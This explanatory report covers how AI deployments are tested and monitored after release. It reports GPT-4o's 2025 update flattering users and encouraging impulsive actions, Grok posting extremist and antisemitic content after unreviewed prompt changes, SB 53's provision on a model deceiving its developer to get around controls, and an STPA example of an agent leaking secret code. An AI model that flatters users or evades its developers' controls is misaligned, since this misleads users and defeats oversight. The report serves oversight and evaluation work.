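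The lawsuits allege that the warning was escalated further than OpenAI's letter suggests. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled that recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it at first hand.

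Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, he said, and political and public-relations considerations play no part. The part of his statement that Bond quotes does not address whether reviewers recommended calling the police. CBS News reported that Altman had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

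The two accounts describe different faults. If OpenAI's account is right, the criteria were too narrow, and a better rule would help. If the plaintiffs are right, someone with other priorities overruled experts who had reached the right answer, and a better rule would achieve little unless it also changed who decides. In both accounts, someone inside the company makes the final decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people examining these safety systems also profit from them.

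More evidence may soon be public. In December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, as Owen reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders should then be better able to judge how clear the warning was, but they would need the company's internal messages from June 2025 to find out who decided what.

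### The GPT-4o update

Escalation paths also carry warnings about the product itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

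OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to launch a model update. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it launched the update.

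The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test measured how much users liked the model, partly through the same kind of rating. People often like to hear that they are right, so a more agreeable model was likely to score well. The testers' doubts were vague, but they came from a check that was more independent of user ratings.

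Once the update was out, the path worked fairly quickly:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

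The change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm before the old version was restored, which is a good reason to prepare a fast partial fix as well as a complete one. Even so, a great many people had used the faulty version for a weekend.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would let behaviour problems block a release, even when the metrics look good and the evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests. The company's own account is unusually frank, but hindsight makes the testers look wiser than they may have seemed then. Testers' unease can't help anyone choose between updates if they feel uneasy about all of them.

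A company can find out how informative testers' doubts are by recording them before each launch. Suppose testers had doubts about 10 of the last 50 updates, and 4 of those 10 caused trouble, compared with 1 of the other 40. The rate of trouble would then be 40% for updates that testers doubted and 2.5% for the rest, which would justify at least a short delay when testers have doubts.

### Testing an escalation path

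An evaluator can test a whole escalation path by planting warnings. At a chatbot company, she might open 50 accounts and write conversations that meet the company's criteria for referral to the police, along with some that look alarming but are innocent, such as a novelist's research for a siege scene. The detector runs as usual, and the reviewers don't know which conversations are planted. A trusted person at the last step does know, and stops any planted referral before it reaches the police.

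With the invented rates from earlier, the detector would flag 45 of the 50 planted threats, reviewers would escalate 36 of those, and decision-makers would act on 18. With only fifty cases, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but the test is enough to show that the company loses the most threats at the decision stage. If the planted users are more explicit than real ones, the detector's score will be too high, so the evaluator should borrow wording from past cases after removing personal details. She should also plant only a few cases, because each one takes a reviewer's time away from a real one.

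*Timed drills* measure delay. The evaluator sends a warning at two in the morning on a public holiday, with one of the owners deliberately unreachable, and records when each person receives it and passes it on. The drill should also include the outside contact, by prior agreement. O'Leary's letter promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, and a call outside office hours is the simplest way to learn whether such a contact works.

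The American nuclear industry already measures how well its escalation paths work. A plant that declares an emergency must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes, and operators rehearse the whole sequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often plants classify emergencies and notify the authorities accurately and on time, in drills and real events over two years. A plant whose rate falls below 90% can expect closer supervision. The comparison with AI is loose, because a reviewer has to interpret a conversation rather than read a pressure gauge. But a technology company can measure pass rates and delays just as well as a power station can.

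An *audit of closed cases* looks for real warnings that staff dismissed. Independent experts re-read a sample of closed cases without knowing who closed them or why. The choice of sample matters a lot. In the invented company, the reviewers close about 99,000 cases, of which 18 are real threats, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The decision-makers turn down 936 cases, of which 36 are real, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four. The auditors can't be certain which people would have acted, but they can measure how often their own decisions differ from the original ones. A company should repeat the audit whenever it changes its criteria, starting with the cases it closed most recently.

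*Near misses* are problems that someone caught by luck or extra effort, such as a report that sat unread until a colleague happened to ask about it. They are more common than disasters, and easier to discuss because nobody was hurt. The pharmacist's methotrexate catch was a near miss, but if the hospital records it only as a success, managers may never learn that her report then took about three days to reach the medical director.

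AI companies have promised some of this work but published few results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company would run exercises for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights or a severe vulnerability in a deployed model. O'Leary's letter committed OpenAI to periodically reviewing the thresholds of its automated detectors. That would improve detection, but the Tumbler Ridge warning was detected and then stopped at the decision stage. Either company could usefully start by publishing how many planted warnings it used, how far each one got and how long it took.

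### Legal duties to report incidents

Some laws set deadlines for reporting certain incidents outside the organisation. The EU's AI Act covers *serious incidents*, in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers *critical safety incidents* involving the models trained with the most computing power.

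| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

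High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit and medical devices. An organisation using one must report any serious incident it identifies to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 73 may therefore bind few deployments for now. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

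SB 53's definition is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control of a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

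All these deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident. A company with slow internal reviews can therefore meet a 15-day deadline months after the first warning, and the deadline never starts for a company that doesn't notice the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, to update those employees monthly on the response, and to inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. This gives employees another way to raise a warning if a manager blocks it.

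Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025, even if both had applied. No one had yet been harmed, and a user's violent conversations are not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear how far that duty extends to private conversations with a chatbot.

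The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have therefore turned to older law. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, cites a California case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. By November it faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. If the courts impose such a duty without also penalising careless reports, companies will have a strong reason to adopt something like the loose rule in the earlier example and report many more innocent people.

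## Evidence gathered after release

A test measures a deployment as it is on the day the test is run. Companies and their customers then keep changing the deployment, so a good result can go out of date without anyone noticing. Evidence from real use can show whether the result still holds and can include failures that no evaluator thought to look for.

### How a deployment drifts

*Configuration drift* is the difference that builds up between the deployment evaluators tested and the one people use. A hospital may edit its assistant's standing instructions, or the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. Someone may also give the assistant another tool, such as email.

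New users can change an assistant's error rate even when the software stays the same. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 1% of doctors' questions and 6% of patients' questions wrongly, because patients leave out more details. If patients ask a tenth of the questions, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If the hospital then advertises the assistant to patients and they ask half of the questions, the rate rises to 3.5%.

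The behavior of an assistant that searches the web can also change because the web has changed. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained why its new model Grok 4 sometimes gave a strange answer when asked for its surname. According to the explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme came from an incident a few days earlier, which had started with a change to the software around the model.

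### The changes to Grok

Grok answers questions on the social network X when users tag it in a post. Early on 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without permission. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) notes that whoever made the change got around xAI's existing review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

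A warning had come three months earlier, in February, when users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder told users an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone.

The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that prepared the bot's input. The update added a set of old instructions, and Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then experimented with the instructions to find which were responsible. It blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, as well as instructions to keep the reader engaged and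 to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which in a thread full of hate speech meant producing more of it. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and did not affect other services that used Grok.

That explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact points out that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions the weekend before, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That change and the accidental one pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

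### What change control would have caught

*Change control* is a procedure that lets a change go live only after someone has recorded it, a second person has approved it and the deployment has passed its tests again. Requiring a second approval would probably have stopped the February and May changes if the software had rejected anything unapproved. In May the rule existed, but an employee could bypass it.

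Approval would have helped less in July, because xAI apparently didn't intend to add the old instructions. Reading the published prompt would not have revealed them either if code added them afterwards. A better safeguard is a program that compares the complete text reaching the model with the approved version and blocks the release if they differ.

Rerunning the tests might also have caught the fault, but only if they included threads with extremist posts, not just isolated, polite questions. If xAI had first sent 1% of requests to the updated bot, the same 16 hours would have produced roughly a hundredth as many bad replies.

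Change control works less well when the people in charge approve a bad instruction, but tests can at least show them what the instruction does. The Decoder reports that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it took a position. xAI could have run the same comparison before each change. But an API test of the prompts alone would not have included the code that failed on 7 July.

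### Sources of evidence from real use

Change control can only test for problems that someone has anticipated. To find other problems, a company needs evidence from real use, and each source of that evidence is incomplete.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Whether a new version does better or worse than the old one | Rare failures and slow harm |
| Log analysis | How common a problem is across many conversations | What people did afterwards |
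| User complaints | Harm outside the conversation | Errors that users don't recognise |
| Outside auditors | Problems the company overlooked or had reason to ignore | Anything their access doesn't cover |
| Incident databases | Kinds of harm that have happened elsewhere | Unreported cases and the amount of use |

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it if nothing goes wrong. If the company chooses those users at random, it can compare them with similar people on the old version, a comparison that the other sources of evidence rarely allow. If the first 10,000 conversations contain no serious failure, the true rate is probably below three in 10,000. In a service with a million conversations a day, that could still mean 300 serious failures daily. The company also has to measure the right outcome, which OpenAI failed to do in its A/B test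 of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Log analysis covers far more conversations, but reading them all would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio system reduces this problem by having a model summarise each conversation without personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Clio is therefore good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. If an assistant told only three patients to take methotrexate daily, their conversations might never form a group large enough for analysts to see. Reading every conversation in full would still not show whether the patients took the drug.

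A complaint can supply that missing fact. A patient's family may write to say what happened. X users spotted the February instruction before xAI acted on it. But people complain only about failures they notice, and a patient who recovers slowly after a slightly wrong dose may never suspect the assistant. A complaint also helps only if the company's escalation path gets it to someone who can act.

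Outside auditors' findings depend on how much access they have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes auditors by how much of a system they can examine. A company's own staff can usually inspect everything, and trusted outside firms and regulators may see documents, logs or some of the internal workings. Researchers and members of the public can generally only type something in and read what comes out. They can find a bad answer, but often can't tell whether the model, the instructions or a search result caused it.

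Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that the scores were fair because they were calibrated, meaning that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for each group. More data would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about the standard for fairness. An organisation that commissions an audit should therefore write down its standard before anyone sees the results.

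### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases involving many companies, mostly from news stories. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Developers can use these records to plan tests. For example, a developer about to give an agent access to a live database can read about the PocketOS case and check for the same mistakes.

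Incident databases are much less useful for finding out how often deployments cause harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that a case has to pass: someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and report it, and then the report has to enter the database. If half of the cases passed each filter, only one in 16 would reach the database. If a more dramatic kind of harm had a 90% chance of passing each filter, about two-thirds of those cases would reach it. The dramatic kind would then appear more than ten times as common, relative to the other, as it really was.

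The incidents most likely to be reported are sudden, shocking and clearly caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can attract attention. A chatbot insulting a celebrity would easily be reported, but a slow loss of skill among doctors probably wouldn't be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found that all of them came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account of the harm.

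Definitions also affect the totals. The OECD's monitor counted a simultaneous outage of several chatbots as an AI incident because people lost access to the service (*Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, 2026). In September 2026, four of the five newest cases on the AI Incident Database's front page involved people misusing a tool, including two police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers. One of those officers had been in the news in 2022, so the cases added in a year can include incidents from earlier years. Researchers who combine databases may also count the same case twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 articles from three collections without removing the overlap.

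Incident databases can't provide a reliable figure for the share of incidents that come from deployment problems such as changed instructions, excessive permissions or missing checks. Both Grok incidents came from added instructions, but a program that classifies the entries labelled them differently. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1072*, on the May case, lists the main cause as "Human" and the intent as "Intentional", while *Incident 1146*, on the July case, lists "AI" and "Unintentional". Those labels are defensible, but neither entry has a coded field for a change to the software around the model, so a researcher can't use the labels to find similar cases.

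Other collections lose the same information. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one main failure to each incident, usually the most immediate one, so the PocketOS deletion would be recorded with one cause instead of four. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked each of 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided and deployed the system, but not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of incidents' causes is still at an early stage. Companies could help by attaching the model version, instructions and list of tools to every incident report.

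### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete database would not show which deployment is safest. *Whose Risks Count?* found OpenAI linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This might mean that its products are unusually dangerous, but OpenAI also has an enormous number of users, and journalists watch it closely. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

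recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that someone records

Suppose Hospital A's assistant gives 240,000 answers in a year and the hospital records 12 wrong doses from it, while Hospital B's gives 20,000 answers and the hospital records 4. The recorded rates are 5 per 100,000 answers at A and 20 at B. If A's pharmacists notice 80% of wrong doses and B's notice 20%, the true rates are about 6 and 100 per 100,000. B's true rate is then roughly 16 times A's, although B recorded a third as many errors.

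The hospitals still don't know whether the assistant is doing harm overall, because they don't know what would have happened without it. If doctors working alone made 30 errors per 100,000 decisions, the assistant would have reduced errors at hospital A and increased them at hospital B.

Trends in incident reports are also hard to interpret, because reporting changes with public attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, which can make harm seem to grow along with use. As AI becomes ordinary, each failure attracts less attention, which reduces reporting. The paper suggests that underreporting is a much larger effect, but no one can measure incidents that were never reported.

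Self-driving cars offer better data than most AI products because regulators require companies to report crashes, and the cars record their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these data are still easy to misuse. California used to require companies to report each *disengagement*, meaning each time a car left automated mode during a test. A company could have fewer disengagements than a rival because its cars were better, or because it tested them on easier roads. Federal crash reports omit the distance driven, and several reports may describe one crash.

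Lin and colleagues list five ways in which such data can fail to support a comparison. Turned round, they become conditions to check:

| Condition | What an evaluator should ask | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the event being counted represent safety? | A car can enter a closed road without crashing |
| Exposure | How many opportunities were there for it to happen? | A larger fleet has more crashes |
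| Domain | Where, and for whom, does the result hold? | City streets differ from freeways |
| Capture | How does each side record events? | Drivers don't report every crash to the police |
| Governance | Who controls the data and the analysis? | The company may be judging its own cars |

They recommend deciding what claim the data must support before collecting them, because a company can't reconstruct exposure it never recorded. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that applying it outside driving needs more work. But the conditions carry over fairly well to the two hospitals, which would have to log how many answers the assistant gave from its first day and how they looked for errors.

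### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes one of the most detailed safety records of any AI deployment. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes with a reported injury, per million miles.

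| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The overall result is equivalent to 841 fewer injury crashes over the distance driven. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

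Human drivers' crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does, so the measured reduction depends heavily on which drivers Waymo is compared with. Comparing Waymo's Los Angeles cars with San Francisco's drivers would give a reduction of 87% instead of 65%, although the cars would be no safer. The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

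### The freeway pause

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

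Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the department said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. The company says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo's good record and the hazard can both be real. The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because the company has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate result. It also counts only crashes with injuries, so a car that drives into a closed lane and happens to miss the workers would not change it.

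Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the danger at freeway closures, which matters more to road workers than the average does. As an invented example, suppose that one mile in 1,000 passes a freeway closure, and that on those miles Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 50 times the average human rate. If their rate elsewhere stayed the same, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 77%.

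The hazard may also recur, because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, as three did near Burlingame. One human driver's carelessness is much weaker evidence of how other drivers will behave. The regulator's response fits the evidence fairly well. It barred the cars from freeways, where the problem occurred, and let them keep carrying passengers on surface streets. Before the cars return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Repeated trials with different kinds of closure could show this, but more miles on city streets would not.

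### Criticism of the comparison

Some critics question the 82% figure even for surface streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles belong to versions that may differ from today's. Waymo does combine miles from different software versions, but replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Both points are sound. The record is good evidence that the programme as a whole has reduced injuries, but weaker evidence about the latest update, and miles past a certain age should be excluded when assessing that update.

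Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. That average is the right comparison for asking how Waymo affects road safety today, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Swiss Re, an insurer, and Waymo partly tested this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, though the study did not isolate sober drivers.

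Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo must report even minor contact, while people often don't call the police. To allow for this, the company assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo hasn't adjusted for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also doesn't report a separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

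Waymo has an interest in the answer, but it also has the best data. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, and recommend open methods and independent replication where possible. Waymo does better here than most AI companies. It uses crash reports it must file with the federal government, and publishes its mileage and the list of crashes so others can repeat the calculation.

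The crash figures also reflect the work of remote staff, who can help when a car meets a situation it can't interpret. Sataua quotes Reimer's remark that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". If Waymo halved the number of staff per car, or another company used the same software without remote staff, the 82% figure would no longer be reliable.

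## Combining the evidence about one deployment

A company deciding whether to launch an agent may have a benchmark score, the results of a planted-case test, a timed drill and reports of incidents elsewhere. These come in different units, and none is enough on its own to make the decision.

An imaginary online shop has an agent to answer customers' messages, look up their orders and request refunds. A payment service compares each request with the order record and pays refunds of up to $200. Employees handle anything larger. The shop's manager has to decide whether to switch the agent on.

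### Finding the hazards

She first needs to know what to test. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system could cause damage, even when none of its parts is broken. It grew out of Leveson's work on system safety, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps.

The manager first lists the *losses*, meaning damage to anything the people involved value, such as money paid out wrongly, customers going without money they are owed, and the exposure of private data. She then lists the *hazards*, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the agent obtains a refund that nobody is owed. The model misreading an order is only one possible cause of this, and listing causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

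Next she draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information they get back. In this shop, she writes the refund policy, the agent sends requests to the payment service, and a finance clerk receives a weekly report. The diagram may already expose a gap. Here, the clerk sees every refund but has no authority to pause the agent.

She then goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

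| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent doesn't request a refund that a customer is owed |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The agent requests a refund for goods the customer kept |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent requests the refund before the parcel is back |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An employee pauses the agent but restarts it before anyone has fixed the fault |

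Finally, she looks for causes. The agent might pay too early because the courier's system marks a parcel as "returned" when the customer prints the label. The courier's system, the agent and the payment service would all be working as designed. A correct command can also fail to take full effect, for example if a pause doesn't stop refunds already in the queue.

Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. STPA is therefore a good way to decide what to test, but it does not estimate how often anything will go wrong.

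*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code outside. One of the unsafe commands is a shutdown that the safety team orders too late after an attempted leak. No test of the model would find that. The exercise was a demonstration on a hypothetical system, so it can't show how much experienced engineers would have missed without STPA. Mylius also cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

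In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn the results into rules that software outside the agent enforces. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease and reveals the reason to colleagues. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it or make it wait for a person's confirmation. The refund shop could block refunds above $200, require a log entry for every refund, allow small refunds once a warehouse has scanned the parcel, and ask an employee to confirm the rest. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model and found no violations, but they had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's requests.

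### From failures to expected loss

To decide which hazards matter most, the manager needs to know how often they occur and how much they cost. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, uses this formula for the average loss from one kind of failure:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H given F) × E[S given H and F]

*F* is a failure, *H* is a harm that follows from it after the safeguards have acted, and *S* is the severity of that harm. E stands for an average and P for a probability, both for a single request in one particular deployment. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is always true for the events it covers. The difficulty is in measuring the three factors, each of which needs its own kind of test:

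| Factor | For the refund agent | How to measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(F) | The agent requests a refund that isn't owed | Give the whole agent a realistic mix of requests | 2% |
| P(H given F) | The money goes out and the shop can't recover it | Plant wrong requests and count how many succeed | 10% |
| E[S given H and F] | The amount lost | Study the shop's records of past mistakes | $60 |

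The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $60 = $0.12 per request. With 100,000 requests a year, the agent would make 2,000 wrong requests, of which 200 would succeed and cost the shop $12,000. At most, a benchmark could help estimate the first factor, the rate of wrong requests.

The formula also helps the manager compare improvements. A model that made half as many mistakes would save $6,000 a year. A safeguard that let through 1% of wrong requests instead of 10% would save $10,800 if the remaining mistakes still cost $60 each on average. If it mainly caught small mistakes and the average rose to $150, it would save $9,000. Srivastava allows for such an increase in an invented comparison, where adding a check raises the average severity of the remaining harm from 60 to 70.

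An average can also hide a rare but very large loss. A fault that paid out $240,000 overnight once in 20 years would cost the same $12,000 a year on average, but it might bankrupt the shop. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate *stress scenario*, a severe but plausible event that the organisation has to show it could survive.

### Harm without a failure

The formula covers only harm that begins with a failure, so it would assign a fault-free agent an expected loss of zero. Such an agent could still do harm by carrying out a bad policy or serving someone who misuses it.

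In a hypothetical case, the shop refuses refunds after 30 days. Each year the agent correctly turns away 1,000 customers whose goods broke after that, and they lose $40 each, or $40,000 in total. The shop also refunds customers who say their parcel was empty, without asking for proof. If 500 people a year make this claim falsely and 30% of them get $80 each, the shop loses $12,000 a year even though the agent followed its instructions.

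Srivastava calculates these losses separately. The one for misuse is

P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × E[S given success]

The chance of an attempt isn't stable, since people who learn that false claims work will make more of them.

In this example, the failure formula captures $12,000 of the $64,000 total. Adding the three amounts is reasonable only if no loss appears twice. For instance, if a fraudster tricks the agent into breaking the policy, the resulting loss belongs under both misuse and failure, and the manager should count it only once.

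The total also counts a dollar lost by a customer the same as a dollar lost by the shop. Some people would deny that enforcing a published policy is a harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, notes that everyone agrees a plane crash is a loss, while harms from AI are often disputed and depend on context. More tests can't settle that dispute, but the manager can ask both customers and accountants which losses should count, and decide before she sees the results.

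### Safeguards that fail together

The payment service lets through 10% of wrong requests, so the manager considers having an employee approve every refund as well. In a separate test, the employee misses 20% of wrong requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, or 40 wrong refunds a year instead of 200.

That is correct only if the employee does equally well on the mistakes that the payment service misses. The general rule is

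P(both miss) = P(service misses) × P(employee misses given that the service missed)

If the service and the employee both rely on the same order record, a wrong record will mislead both, much as AI checkers with a shared blind spot miss the same errors. If the service lets through 10% of wrong requests and the employee misses 70% of those, 7% succeed, or 140 out of 2,000 a year. Without knowing how often the two miss the same requests, we can conclude from their separate miss rates only that the combined rate is between 0% and 10%. An employee with hundreds of refunds to approve each day may also miss more wrong requests than in a quiet test.

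The *STPA Handbook* gives an aircraft example of such a calculation going badly wrong. A manufacturer had calculated that its lithium-ion battery cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one of these cases, valves should have directed the smoke out of the plane, but the battery fault that caused the smoke had also cut power to the valves.

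Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that software and people don't fail at random, so engineers shouldn't assign them failure probabilities as they would to a corroding tank. This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a fixed property of the payment service. But the manager can still measure how many of a realistic set of wrong requests get through, if she applies the result only to similar requests. As with AI checkers, she should send the same planted cases through both safeguards.

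### How many planted cases are enough

She plants 60 wrong requests, and the service and the employee between them stop every one. That doesn't mean the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 60 cases, the bound is about 5%, because a higher miss rate would probably have produced at least one miss. The last column multiplies each bound by the agent's 2,000 wrong requests a year.

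| Cases with no misses | The miss rate is probably below | Wrong refunds a year could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 200 |
| 60 | 5% | 100 |
| 299 | 1% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 |

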